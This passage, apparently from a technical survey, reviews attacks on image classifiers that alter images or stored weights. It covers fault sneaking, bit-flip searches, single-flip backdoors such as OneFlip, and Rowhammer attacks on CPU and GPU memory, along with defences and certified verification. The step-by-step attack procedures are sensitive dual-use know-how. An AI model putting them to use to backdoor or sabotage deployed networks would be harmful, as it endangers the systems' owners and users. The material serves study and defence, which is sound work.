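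Zhao and colleagues report that changing the label of a single image with Liu and colleagues' method lowered test accuracy, in the best case, by 3.86 percentage points on MNIST and 2.35 on CIFAR-10. An adversarial example also changes the label of a single image, and it doesn't affect how the network classifies other images, but the attacker has to be able to alter the image.

### Changing some labels and holding others fixed

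Zhao and colleagues' *fault sneaking attack* puts the other images into the optimisation problem. The attacker collects $R$ images, chooses new labels for $S$ of them, and requires the remaining $R-S$ to keep their correct labels. Writing $t_j$ for the label that image $x_j$ should end up with, the problem is

$$\min_{\Delta}\;D(\Delta)+\sum_{j=1}^{R}c_j\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t_j}Z_i(x_j;\theta+\Delta)-Z_{t_j}(x_j;\theta+\Delta),\;0\Big).$$

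$D$ is either the number of changed parameters or the L2 length of the change. Each term in the sum is Carlini and Wagner's logit gap.

The number of changed parameters has no useful gradient, so Zhao and colleagues split the problem in two with a standard technique called the alternating direction method of multipliers. The attacker keeps two versions of the change. The first is made sparse by setting to zero any entry whose square is below $2/\rho$, where $\rho$ is a constant. With $\rho=200$, only changes larger than 0.1 in magnitude remain. The second follows the gradient to produce the labels the attacker wants while staying close to the first. After each round, the attacker adds the difference between the two versions to a running total, which pulls them together in the next round.

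The experiments used one network for each dataset, with clean accuracies of 99.5% on MNIST and 79.5% on CIFAR-10. These accuracies are almost the same as those of the undefended networks that Carlini and Wagner attacked. Zhao and colleagues first attacked each of the three fully connected layers of the MNIST network, without requiring any other images to keep their classifications ($R=S$).

| Layer attacked | Parameters in the layer | Changed, for 1 image | Changed, for 4 images | Changed, for 16 images |
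|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fully connected | 205,000 | 14,016 | 40,649 | 120,597 |
| Second fully connected | 40,200 | 5,390 | 14,086 | 34,069 |
| Last | 2,010 | 222 | 682 | 1,755 |

The last layer takes the fewest changes because it acts on the logits directly. Even so, 222 changes is far above the minimum, because the attack had no other images to protect and could have succeeded by raising one output bias. These counts are loose upper bounds on the number of changes needed, as many of the early distances for input attacks were on the true minimum distance.

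In another test, Zhao and colleagues let the attack change only the last layer's biases. It changed two biases for one image and four for two images, and failed every time for four or more images. Bias changes can fail because different images may require opposite changes. For example, getting a 3 classified as a 7 requires the bias for "7" to rise relative to the bias for "3", while getting a 7 classified as a 3 requires the reverse. Changing weights can achieve both because their effect depends on the image.

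The changes were also large. With ten images and one label to change, the version of the attack that minimises the number of altered parameters changed 1,026 of them, with an L2 length of 863. If that length is in the weights' own units, the typical change was about 27, whereas trained weights mostly lie between −1 and 1. The version that minimises the L2 length altered 1,431 parameters by about 10 each. An 8-bit quantised network couldn't store most of these values, since its scale ends at the largest weight in the layer.

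Accuracy after an attack depends mostly on how many images the attacker holds fixed. The table gives accuracy on the full test sets after attacks on the last layer.

| Dataset | Images used ($R$) | 1 label to change | 4 labels to change | 16 labels to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 50 | 85.2% | 64.7% | 29.7% |
| MNIST | 200 | 96.7% | 95.4% | 92.6% |
| MNIST | 1,000 | 98.7% | 98.1% | 96.9% |
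| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 57.7% | 44.9% | 18.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 200 | 72.3% | 69.6% | 35.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 78.5% | 77.5% | 76.4% |

With 1,000 images, the fault sneaking attack lowered accuracy by 0.8 points on MNIST and 1.0 on CIFAR-10 when changing one label. This is a clear improvement on Liu and colleagues' gradient descent attack, as Zhao and colleagues say, but it depends on 999 extra images that the older attack doesn't use. With 50 images, the fault sneaking attack lowered accuracy by 14.3 points on MNIST and 21.8 on CIFAR-10, far more than the older attack at its best, and on CIFAR-10 it was still worse with 200.

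The column for 16 labels also makes the attack look slightly better than it was. The attack succeeded almost every time when the attacker wanted to change fewer than ten labels. Above that, the success rate fell, and usually only about ten labels changed regardless of the target. Zhao and colleagues call this the network's tolerance for hidden faults. It may equally reflect the limits of the attack, which altered only the last layer in these tests and had already failed to find much smaller changes.

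Holding more images fixed sometimes reduced the number of altered parameters. On MNIST, with up to four labels to change, the number tended to fall as $R$ rose from 200 to 1,000. This couldn't happen in an exact minimisation, because adding conditions can't make the smallest solution any smaller. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the extra images keep the altered network closer to the original, which would help an approximate search find a better solution.

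### The progressive bit search

All these attacks can set a parameter to any value. Rakin, He and Fan's bit-flip attack of 2019 works on quantised networks and can only turn individual bits over, which bounds each change. Its purpose is to destroy accuracy with as few flips as possible. There are far too many combinations of bits to try, so the attack picks them one at a time, in a procedure called the *progressive bit search*:

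1. Run a batch of images through the network and compute the slope of the loss with respect to every stored bit.
2. In each layer, find the bit with the steepest slope among those whose flip should raise the loss.
3. Flip that bit, run the batch again, write down the loss and flip the bit back. Do this for every layer.
4. Compare the losses and permanently flip the bit that gave the highest one.
5. Go back to step 1 with the damaged network, and stop when its accuracy is close to chance.

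Step 3 includes a trial because a slope predicts only the effect of a small change. Flipping the highest bit of an 8-bit weight moves it by 128 steps, and the slope of the loss may change considerably over that distance. Recomputing the slopes after every flip serves the same purpose as in PGD.

*T-BFA* (2020) reports that this attack needed 28 bit flips to reduce the CIFAR-10 accuracy of an 8-bit ResNet-20, a small convolutional network, from 91.9% to 10.27%. A ResNet-20 has roughly 270,000 weights, or 2.2 million bits. The search tries about 20 layers for each flip, so it runs one batch about 560 times. At 128 images per batch, that is about 72,000 forward passes, compared with 200,000 forward and backward passes for a 20-step PGD attack on the CIFAR-10 test set.

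The best-known result for the attack is on ImageNet, where 13 bit flips reduced the accuracy of an 8-bit ResNet-18 from 69.8% to 0.1%, which is chance for 1,000 classes. Rakin and colleagues give the network's size as 93 million bits, which is consistent with about 11.7 million parameters at 8 bits each. Raghapur and Stamp (2026), in *On the Effect of Bit-Level Parameter Perturbations in Machine Learning*, misreport this as 93 million parameters, which is eight times too many.

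Raghapur and Stamp ran a similar search on two other kinds of neural network, neither convolutional, that classify Android apps as harmful or harmless from 215 yes-or-no features. Accuracy declined more gradually than in Rakin and colleagues' experiments, although some layers were still very sensitive. The two studies used different tasks, networks and searches. Raghapur and Stamp's search chose flips by the drop in accuracy instead of the rise in the loss. Accuracy changes only when a predicted label changes, so it may be a poor guide to which flips to combine.

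### Flips aimed at a chosen label

A greedy search can miss better combinations of bit flips, and *T-BFA* contains good evidence that the original search does. *T-BFA* uses the same kind of search but aims for a particular wrong label. The version that sends images of every class to one target class reached 100% success on CIFAR-10 for every target and on both networks tested. That leaves the network at chance accuracy, so this version does as much damage as the untargeted attack. In a comparison on 8-bit networks, *T-BFA* reports 4 flips for this version and 28 for the untargeted attack.

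The single bias attack suggests why the more specific goal is easier to reach. A few weights in the last layer can push one class's logit above all the others, if they carry signals that are strong for most images. An attacker who only maximises the average loss may cause other kinds of damage first. Using 28 flips as the measure of the network's robustness would have overestimated it by a factor of seven.

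The other network in these tests was a VGG-11, an older convolutional design. The attack needed fewer flips on it than on the ResNet-20 for every target class, even though the VGG-11 has many more weights. Bai and colleagues cite earlier findings that larger networks resist bit flips better, but size evidently doesn't help in every case.

*T-BFA* also includes attacks that make a network classify images of one class as one other class. For every pair of CIFAR-10 classes, the plain version succeeded on all of the source images, using an average of 1 to 7.4 bit flips depending on the pair. A stealthy version, which unlike the plain version tries to preserve accuracy on the other eight classes, needed fewer than 10 flips for most pairs.

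Bai and colleagues pursue an even narrower goal, changing the label of one particular image. They replace the greedy search with an optimization problem in which every bit is an unknown and at most $k$ bits can flip. They attack only the last-layer weights for the image's correct class and the target class. One loss raises the target class's logit on the chosen image and lowers the correct class's logit, while a second loss keeps the labels of a set of ordinary images correct.

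Bits can't change gradually, which would normally rule out gradients. Bai and colleagues get around this by replacing the condition that every bit is 0 or 1 with two conditions on ordinary numbers. For a list $b$ of $V$ values,

$$b\in\{0,1\}^V\quad\text{exactly when}\quad b\in[0,1]^V\ \text{ and }\ \big\|b-\tfrac12\big\|_2^2=\tfrac V4 .$$

A value between 0 and 1 differs from 1/2 by at most 1/2, so its squared distance from 1/2 is at most 1/4. The squared distances of all $V$ values can sum to $V/4$ only if every value is exactly 0 or 1. The solver can use fractional values in intermediate steps and still finish with every bit equal to 0 or 1.

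On an 8-bit ResNet-18 for ImageNet, this attack changed the label of the chosen image every time, using 7.37 bit flips on average, and accuracy on other images fell by 0.09%. The earlier conference version, *Targeted Attack against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits* (2021), also tested CIFAR-10, with 100 images for each of the ten target labels. It gave the attacker 128 ordinary images to help preserve accuracy. The paper sensibly excluded those images when measuring the remaining accuracy, because the attack tries to keep their labels correct.

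### Backdoors that need a single flip

Bai and colleagues also let the attacker design a trigger, and solve for the trigger and the flips together. On the same ImageNet network, this took an average of 3.4 flips. The network gave the target label to 95.63% of images with the trigger, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by 0.05%. Attacking nearly every image with the trigger therefore took fewer flips than attacking one unaltered image, because the attacker also changes the input.

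*Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of bit flips to one with an attack called OneFlip, which targets networks with 32-bit floating-point weights. Flipping a weight's highest exponent bit can disable the whole network, which would reveal the backdoor, so OneFlip flips one of the other seven exponent bits.

A positive 32-bit weight has the value $2^{e-127}(1+m)$, where $e$ is the exponent and $m$ is a fraction between 0 and 1. For a weight of 0.75, $e$ is 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the last bit of $e$ gives 01111111, or 127, and the weight becomes 1.5. The attack looks for positive weights in the last layer whose exponent starts with 0 and has exactly one other 0. Flipping the other 0 gives 127, so the new weight lies between 1 and 2, whatever it was before. For example, 0.3 becomes 1.2 and 0.1 becomes 1.6.

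A weight of 1.5 is large for a last layer but does little by itself. The attack goes on as follows:

1. Try the flip for each suitable weight on a set of ordinary images, and discard the weight if accuracy falls by more than 0.1%.
2. Each remaining weight connects a neuron in the layer before to one class. Design a trigger that makes this neuron's output very large, say 10 where it would normally be 0.1.
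3. Test the weight and its trigger together on the ordinary images, and keep the pair only if all of them get the target label.
4. Flip the bit in the real network and submit images with the trigger.

In the example, the neuron now adds $10\times1.5=15$ to the target's logit when the trigger is present and 0.15 when it is absent. It adds less to the other classes' logits because their weights from this neuron are smaller.

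To make the trigger, the attacker blends a pattern $P$ into the image,

$$x'=(1-m)\,x+m\,P,$$

and uses gradient descent to choose both the pattern and the mask $m$, which here says how strongly the pattern covers each pixel. A penalty on the sum of the mask's values keeps the trigger faint. Earlier backdoor attacks mostly began with a trigger and searched for bits to suit it. Li and colleagues do it the other way round, and this is largely what allows them to manage with one bit.

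A CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with 87.45% clean accuracy had 789 weights with a suitable exponent among the 5,120 in its last layer, with at least 69 for each class. The table compares OneFlip with two other attacks on that network.

| Attack | Bits flipped | Triggered images given the target label | Clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TBT, adapted to 32-bit weights | 2,051 | 96.86% | 1.26 points |
| DeepVenom | 20.7 | 96.83% | – |
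| OneFlip | 1 | 99.96% | 0.01 points |

The comparison is a bit harsh on TBT, which is meant for quantised networks, where it needs on the order of a hundred flips. DeepVenom attacks while the owner is still fine-tuning the network, so there is no finished network to provide a reference accuracy. OneFlip did equally well on a VGG-16 and on a more accurate ResNet-18 (94.46% clean accuracy).

Li and colleagues tested the flip and the trigger separately. With only the flip, the network gave the target label to 10.24% of CIFAR-10 images, close to the roughly 10% that belong to that class. With only the trigger, it gave that label to 14.26%. The trigger therefore would not have worked as an adversarial example on the original network.

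They also ran a targeted universal perturbation, using the same 1,024 ordinary images and no flip, and it succeeded on 44.15% of images. Earlier targeted universal perturbations had passed 80% on CIFAR-10, so an input attacker can do better than 44%. Li and colleagues set no L-infinity or L2 budget for their trigger, so we can't tell how its size compares with a change of 8/255.

Retraining the network makes the attack harder. After Li and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 network a little further, the average success rate over all the prepared pairs of weight and trigger fell to about 13%, even though the attacker could now try other exponent bits of the same weight, but the best pair still reached 99.88%. An attacker who can't read the retrained weights would have to find that pair by flipping bits and submitting images.

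Quantised networks are also vulnerable to single-flip backdoors. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* reports an average success rate of 98.9% over several networks and datasets, including CIFAR-10. A flip can't push an 8-bit weight beyond its range, but it can move the weight from near zero to the maximum. For example, a weight stored as −1 is 11111111 in binary, and flipping the highest bit turns it into 127.

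### What the attacker has to know and do

In nearly all of these experiments, the attacker knows every weight and usually where each one is stored in memory. Access to images is less essential. The gradient descent attack uses only the image it targets, and some attacks from 2025 use none. These flip the sign bits of large weights in positions that many later computations depend on. A sign flip turns a weight $w$ into $-w$, a change of $2|w|$, so large weights are the natural choice even without a gradient.

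The attacker also has to make every flip exactly as planned. The progressive bit search chooses each flip for a network that already has the earlier ones. If the third flip fails, the remaining flips were chosen for a different network, and the published counts don't show how much damage they would do. OneFlip avoids this problem because it uses only one flip, but if that flip fails there is no backdoor.

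Simulated attacks are weaker when researchers allow only the faults they have managed to produce in a device. *An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models* describes simulations of this kind on a four-layer MNIST network. A single fault in the last hidden layer was not guaranteed to cause an error, and mislabelling half of the images took faults in up to 40% of that layer's neurons. An attacker who could choose one output bias and set it to any value would make the network mislabel 90% of the images.

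The experiments also cover few networks. Zhao and colleagues tested one per dataset, *T-BFA* tested two on CIFAR-10, and Li and colleagues tested three. RobustBench ranks far more CIFAR-10 networks, all at stated budgets. Attacks on weights have no customary budget like 8/255. Some experimenters count parameters and others count bits, in 8-bit or 32-bit networks, and they stop their attacks at different points. A result of 4 flips in one paper and 28 in another may therefore reflect the goal and the search more than the network.

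## Tests on deployed services and real hardware

Researchers have tested input attacks on commercial services and printed photographs, and parameter attacks on real memory chips. An attack that works in simulation may fail on real hardware because a camera blurs the attacker's changes to an image or a memory chip cannot flip the chosen bit.

### Commercial services trained on MNIST

In 2016, Papernot and colleagues tried their substitute attack on three commercial services. Each service trained a classifier on digits that the researchers uploaded, then answered queries about new images. Their main target was a neural network hosted by MetaMind. For the Amazon and Google services, they started with 100 digits and trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, as the substitute. In all three attacks, they altered 10,000 MNIST test digits by up to 0.3 per pixel.

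| Service | Clean accuracy | Queries to train the substitute | Altered digits mislabelled | Success rate on digits labelled correctly before the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMind | 94.97% | 9,600 | 84.24% | at least 83% |
| Amazon | 92.17% | 800 | 96.19% | at least 95% |
| Google | 92% | 800 | 88.94% | at least 87% |

The last column assumes that every digit the service misread before the attack stayed misread, so the true rates may be slightly higher. The error rate of Google's classifier rose to 97.17% when the attack used 6,400 queries and a neural network as the substitute.

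Amazon's documentation indicated that its classifier was also a logistic regression, the same form as the softmax classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked. The softmax classifier failed on nearly every digit, with slightly smaller perturbations, when the attacker could read its weights. Hiding the weights therefore gave Amazon's classifier little protection.

Papernot and colleagues also tried to harden Google's classifier by uploading adversarial examples along with the training digits. The resulting classifier mislabelled 8.75% of clean digits and 100% of altered ones. This was a weak form of adversarial training, because they could not generate new examples at each training step on the service.

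The researchers used real services but attacked their own classifiers, which were trained only on MNIST. The closest comparison with CIFAR-10 is a traffic-sign network that Papernot and colleagues trained themselves on 32-by-32-pixel photographs. It mislabelled between 64.24% and 69.03% of altered sign images, again at a perturbation budget of 0.3, though this budget was measured on rescaled pixel values.

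### Printed photographs

Kurakin and colleagues tested whether adversarial changes survive printing. They used ImageNet photographs, not MNIST or CIFAR-10, and the attacker could read the weights of the target network, Inception v3. They printed clean and altered photographs on an office printer and took pictures of the pages with a phone in ordinary indoor light. Software then cropped each printed photograph out of the phone picture and straightened it.

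They compared the fast gradient sign method, their repeated small-step attack, and a version of that repeated attack that aims for the class the network considers least likely. Each test used 102 randomly chosen photographs. The first three columns of numbers give the network's accuracy. The last gives the share of successful adversarial images that the network labelled correctly after they were printed and photographed.

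| Attack at 16/255 | Altered image files | Pictures of altered prints | Pictures of clean prints | Successful changes undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% | 12.5% |
| Repeated small steps | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% | 40.4% |
| Repeated steps, least likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% | 72.2% |

Printing reversed the ranking of the attacks. The attack that fooled the network on 99% of the image files lowered accuracy on the printed ones by only about 11 points, while the one-step attack remained almost as effective as before. Repeated steps produce finer changes, which a printer and camera destroy more easily. With changes limited to 8/255 per pixel, printing undid a third of the successful one-step changes and 86.3% of those aimed at the least likely class.

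An attacker can also choose the images on which the attack works best before printing. Kurakin and colleagues selected images that the network labelled correctly when clean and wrongly, with at least 80% confidence, when altered. Accuracy on the printed images fell to 5.1% for the one-step attack. For the two attacks that take repeated steps, it was 60.0% and 87.5%, higher than for randomly chosen images. They suggest that repeated steps often reach high confidence through delicate combinations of pixel values that printing destroys.

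Some of the prints also fooled a phone's image-recognition app that used a different network. The demonstration did not include a success rate. Wiyatno and colleagues caution that the printed examples seem to work only in limited conditions, with the page directly in front of the camera and little variation in light, distance or angle.

*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) describes a newer test with six ImageNet photographs, an iPhone 13 Pro and perturbation budgets from 2 to 16 out of 255. Printing destroyed the changes made by the ordinary one-step attack and by PGD, so the network labelled the pictures correctly. When the attacker instead computed the loss from the network's predictions for the printed and photographed images, accuracy fell to zero in many cases. These adapted images were poor at fooling the network as files, so neither success nor failure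 on a file reliably predicts the result on paper.

The ordinary one-step attack survived printing much better in the 2016 experiment than in the 2024 one. Six photographs are too few to explain the difference. Both teams ran the classifier themselves, so we can't use either experiment to update the 2016 success rates for commercial services.

### Rowhammer and the cells that can flip

Computer memory stores each bit as electric charge in a tiny cell, with the cells arranged in rows. The charge leaks away, so the memory refreshes it many times a second. Accessing one row very frequently makes the neighbouring rows leak faster, and if a cell loses too much charge before the next refresh, its bit flips. This effect, called *Rowhammer*, can let a program change data that it has no permission to write.

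The attacker must be able to run a program on the same machine as the network, for example as another customer of a cloud service. Only some memory cells can flip, and which ones varies from chip to chip. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* cites measurements on 40 memory modules, in which between 0.11 and 2,065 of every million bits flipped, with a median of 33.

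These limits matter most to an attacker who needs particular bits. Suppose the attack requires $r$ exact bits, each cell can flip with probability $p$, and the network's data could sit in any of $m$ blocks of memory, shared equally among the $r$ bits. The paper estimates the chance that all $r$ bits can flip as

$$P=\Big(1-(1-p)^{m/r}\Big)^{r}.$$

With one gigabyte of memory to choose from, $m$ is about 262,000. On a module where one cell in 100 million can flip, the chance of finding a single exact bit is 0.26%. On the median module, a single exact bit is almost certain to be available, but the chance of finding 28 exact bits is about $10^{-16}$. Gradient-based searches need about 28 flips on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-20, so a list of bits chosen in simulation will almost never work unchanged on real memory.

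### DeepHammer and attacks on graphics processors

*DeepHammer* (Yao, Rakin and Fan, 2020) dealt with this by restricting the gradient search to bits that the particular memory could flip. Its attacker knows all the weights. On real machines, the attack brought the accuracy of 8-bit networks close to random guessing with 2 to 24 flips, across 12 designs and four datasets of images and speech. *BitFlipScope* (Karamat, Saif and Chamon, 2025) counts 11 designs in its summary and adds that MobileNet-V2 lost more than 75% of its accuracy after two flips, while ResNets needed over 20.

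These counts are similar to those from simulations, so the physical limits don't seem to require many extra flips. This is probably because many different sets of bits would ruin a network, as Yao and colleagues found, and the attacker needs only one set that can be flipped in memory. Precision still matters, since flipping extra bits outside the chosen set surprisingly reduced the damage, and 100 random flips lowered a CIFAR-10 ResNet-20's accuracy by less than 1%.

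DeepHammer attacked ordinary computer memory, but most large networks run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) produced the first Rowhammer flips on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000. They found only eight flips, but a single flip was enough to lower the accuracy of five well-known image classifiers by 56% to 80%, because the networks stored their weights as 16-bit floating-point numbers and the flip hit the highest exponent bit. The researchers reported the problem to NVIDIA, which confirmed it.

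The 2025 count of eight flips was low more because the attack was weak than because GPU memory is resistant. *GPUThor* (2026) reports 57,247 flips on an A6000, where the GPUHammer method produced 22 in the same tests. The most vulnerable of the four cards tested, an A5000, had 377,000 flips per gigabyte, not far below the 550,000 that the paper gives as the worst case for ordinary DDR4 memory.

### CoarseHammer, which needs no weight values

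*Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* introduces CoarseHammer, an attack that does not require flipping exact bits. The attacker has to know the network's design, but not its weights, gradients or test images.

Quantisation usually limits the damage a bit flip can do, but an 8-bit network typically stores its biases as 32-bit integers, and flipping a high bit in one can change it enormously. CoarseHammer exploits this exception. Liu and colleagues had already shown that one large enough change to a bias can determine which label the network outputs. CoarseHammer doesn't aim for a particular label, so nearly any large change is enough.

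The researchers first assumed *ideal placement*, meaning that every bit they picked would flip. They tested six small networks, of which four were trained on CIFAR-10, one on photographs with or without people, and one on spoken words. They ran 1,000 trials on each network, flipping bits at random positions in the high-precision numbers. On every network, at least 89.8% of trials reduced accuracy to chance within 32 flips. ResNet50 was the hardest to disrupt, with a median of 14 flips among successful trials.

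A control experiment spread the flips at random over all the parameters. With up to 64 flips, median accuracy was almost unchanged on five of the six networks. Both experiments picked bits without looking at their values, so the attack's success depends on where the flips land.

The sixth network, the speech classifier DS-CNN, fell to chance accuracy in 33.4% of the control runs. High-precision numbers hold 9.7% of its bits, so about six of 64 random flips land in them on average. In the network with the smallest share, 0.2%, the average is about 0.13 flips. Random hardware faults are thus much less dangerous than a deliberate attack, but the size of the difference depends on the network.

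On a desktop computer with real memory, the researchers prepared 16 small blocks of vulnerable memory and measured the median accuracy after the attack. The results cover five of the six networks.

| Network and task | Clean accuracy | Chance accuracy | Median accuracy after the attack | Average number of flips in the targeted numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet8, CIFAR-10 | 78.0% | 11.2% | 10.5% | 2.7 |
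| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 95.9% | 11.2% | 9.3% | 11.7 |
| ResNet50, CIFAR-10 | 96.1% | 11.2% | 21.6% | 9.7 |
| MobileNetV1, people in photographs | 85.4% | 50% | 52.8% | 3.9 |
| DS-CNN, spoken words | 92.0% | 9.6% | 9.9% | 2.8 |

Chance is 11.2% for CIFAR-10 because the researchers used a random sample of 1,000 images whose classes weren't quite equal in size. ResNet50 probably stayed above chance because it received too few flips. It received 9.7 on average, compared with the median of 14 it needed under ideal placement.

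A median also does not show how many attempts failed. With four blocks of vulnerable memory instead of 16, ResNet8 and DS-CNN received no flip in more than half of the attempts, because their targeted numbers occupy so little memory. Using more blocks raised the share of attempts with at least one flip to 83% or more. With 16 blocks, stray flips crashed the program in fewer than 3% of attempts on these networks.

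CoarseHammer's advantage over earlier attacks is largest on memory with very few flippable cells. In simulations with one such cell in 100 million, CoarseHammer reduced accuracy to chance in up to 84% of runs, while DeepHammer and two other attacks never did. DeepHammer did better than CoarseHammer in four of 24 comparisons when the researchers counted any 10% relative loss of accuracy as a success.

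All these hardware experiments ran on the researchers' own networks. They show that the flips are physically possible, but they don't measure how often an attacker could get onto the same machine as a commercial network and stay there undetected.

### Protecting the memory

Most DDR4 memory already has some protection against Rowhammer. It detects heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbours early. The desktop in the CoarseHammer experiment had this protection, and Lin and colleagues bypassed defences of this kind in GPU memory. A newer scheme counts accesses to every row, but in 2025 Lin and colleagues knew of no commercial system that used it.

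The case for keeping different users' data physically apart is stronger. Citadel, a system that does this, uses 7.2% more memory on average, and the CoarseHammer paper acknowledges that such isolation would stop its attack. A network that runs alone on its machine has the same protection, as long as no attacker can run a program there.

*Error-correcting memory*, or ECC, stores extra check bits with the data. A common code adds 8 bits to every 64 and can correct one flip per group and detect two. The flips in DeepHammer lie in different layers, so this code should correct most of them. Lin and colleagues assumed that ECC was off. They note that cloud customers can switch it off on GPUs, where it can slow the processor and take up memory.

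ECC isn't a complete defence, because three or more flips in the same group can escape it. Earlier researchers have produced Rowhammer flips in memory with ECC, and *GPUThor* presents its stronger attack as a way to exploit GPUs with ECC. *BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) also objects that the overhead grows with the number of flips the code must correct. This is a fair point about stronger codes, but the common code adds only 12.5% to the memory, however many groups contain a flip.

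### Checking the network as it runs

An integrity check compares the stored parameters, or a short summary such as a checksum, with a trusted record. Many checks cover only the parts of a model that a gradient-based search would target. One protects the highest bits of 8-bit weights, and another checks the layers that such a search would choose. CoarseHammer flips bits elsewhere, so the paper argues that these defences would miss the flips, but it doesn't test this. Extending a checksum to the biases should add little overhead, since they make up a tiny share of the parameters.

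Other checks also have gaps. Karamat and colleagues' method for vision transformers sets the lowest bit of each parameter so that the parameter has an even number of ones. A single flip makes that number odd, and the network then replaces the parameter with zero. Accuracy stayed above 85% when up to about 20 of every million bits were wrong, but two flips in the same parameter keep the number even, so the check misses them.

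Another method, designed for language models, feeds a fixed test input through the network and compares the result with a stored copy. Karamat and colleagues point out that one input may leave some weights unused, and that an attacker who knows the input could exploit this. A single-flip backdoor would be hard to find this way if the neuron feeding into the altered weight outputs zero for the test input.

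CoarseHammer tests two defences that act while the network runs. The first, *range restriction*, cuts off internal values larger than those seen on training data. It left the attack's success rate unchanged on all six networks, because 8-bit networks already cut off values at nearly the same limits. With stricter limits for each channel, the success rate fell from 89.8% to 66.5% on ResNet50 but stayed above 96% on the other five networks.

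The second defence runs a smaller *shadow model* beside the main network and repeats the computation whenever their labels differ. After 20 flips in each network, it flagged more than 96% of inputs. Repeating the computation didn't help because the damaged parameters were still in memory. The alarm could still prompt an operator to reload the parameters from a clean copy, but the shadow model raised false alarms 9% of the time before any attack.

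Continued training offers little protection against CoarseHammer, although it disrupts attacks that depend on exact weights. The researchers trained each of the six networks for 50 more epochs while flipping up to four bits per epoch. Accuracy fell to chance in every run on four of the networks, and ResNet50's mean accuracy fell from 96.1% to 24.6%.

*BARE-AI* proposes a monitor built into the processor. The monitor tracks statistics of each layer's outputs, such as the share of zeros, and a small classifier flags abnormal values. Rahaman and colleagues report up to 98% detection accuracy on image networks under simulated bit flips, and at least 93.8% against attackers who tried to keep the statistics normal. The monitor added less than 3% to energy use and about 10% to computing time.

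Rahaman and colleagues measured the detector's accuracy in software, using a combination of three machine-learning models, but estimated its hardware overhead for a much smaller neural network that would replace those models on the chip. The smaller network may detect fewer attacks. Even at 98% accuracy, one in 50 checks of an undamaged network would raise a false alarm if errors were equally common on damaged and undamaged networks.

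## What has been proved about changes to images and to weights

A failed attack doesn't prove that a network is robust, because a better attack might have succeeded. A *verifier* is a program that tries to prove that the network labels an image correctly under every change within the budget. The network's certified accuracy is the share of test images for which the verifier succeeds. The true robust accuracy lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under the strongest known attack.

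For an image $x$ with the correct label $y$, the verifier has to show that

$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\;\min_{i\neq y}\;\big(Z_y(x+\delta)-Z_i(x+\delta)\big)>0,$$

so that the correct class keeps its lead over every other class. An attack also searches for this minimum, but the lowest lead it finds may be higher than the true minimum. A proof needs a number that is certain not to be higher.

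### Exact verification

In 2017 Vincent Tjeng and colleagues wrote this as a *mixed-integer program*, an optimisation problem in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. Once we know which ReLU units output zero, the rest of the network is a weighted sum, which is easy to minimise exactly. Each unit therefore needs one extra unknown, $a$, which is either 0 or 1. If the unit's input $u$ lies between $l<0$ and $h>0$ for all permitted images, then its output $v$ must satisfy

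$$v\ge 0,\qquad v\ge u,\qquad v\le h\,a,\qquad v\le u-l(1-a).$$

With $a=0$ these conditions force $v=0$, and with $a=1$ they force $v=u$. The solver minimises the lead of the correct class under these conditions. If it finishes, the result is either a proof of robustness or an actual adversarial example.

A verifier often doesn't finish, because every unit that could be on or off doubles the number of cases, and thirty such units give about a billion. A unit whose input can't change sign needs no extra unknown, so tight estimates of $l$ and $h$ save a lot of work. Current verifiers first try quick approximate bounds, and split a unit into its two cases only where those bounds are too loose. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) allowed 1,000 seconds per image, and verifying the CIFAR-10 networks from one training method at 2/255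 took 1,311 hours. If the verifier runs out of time on an image, that image counts as uncertified, even though the network may be robust on it.

### Interval bounds

A much faster method calculates a range for every number in the network, one layer at a time. Suppose an image has two pixels, $x_1=0.6$ and $x_2=0.4$, and a small network computes

$$h_1=\max(0,\,x_1-x_2),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,x_1+x_2),\qquad \text{lead}=h_2-2h_1-0.1 .$$

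On the unaltered image the lead is 0.5. With a budget of 0.05, $x_1$ lies between 0.55 and 0.65 and $x_2$ between 0.35 and 0.45. Then $h_1$ is between 0.1 and 0.3 and $h_2$ is between 0.9 and 1.1. The lead is therefore at least $0.9-0.6-0.1=0.2$, so no permitted change can alter the label.

With a budget of 0.1, the ranges are 0 to 0.4 for $h_1$ and 0.8 to 1.2 for $h_2$, so the lower limit on the lead is $0.8-0.8-0.1=-0.1$ and the proof fails. The image is still robust, because the true minimum lead is 0.1. The limit is too low because it combines the largest $h_1$, which requires $x_1=0.7$, with the smallest $h_2$, which requires $x_1=0.5$, and one pixel can't have both values. Intervals omit such dependencies at every layer, so the bounds usually become looser with depth.

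Sven Gowal and colleagues showed in 2018 that training can compensate for this. They computed the training loss from the worst ends of the output intervals, which pushes the network towards weights that keep the intervals narrow. The true worst-case loss is at most this loss and at least the loss from a PGD attack. Mao, Balauca and Vechev point out in *CTBENCH* (2024) that more precise bounds usually produce worse networks when used in training. Researchers attribute this to a rougher loss that is harder to minimise.

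Newer training methods mix the two kinds of loss. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) starts with an adversarially trained teacher network. It then trains a second network of the same design to give each attacked image the probabilities that the teacher gives the clean version, and adds the interval loss with a small coefficient. The mixed loss is no longer a bound, so a verifier has to prove robustness after training.

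### Randomised smoothing

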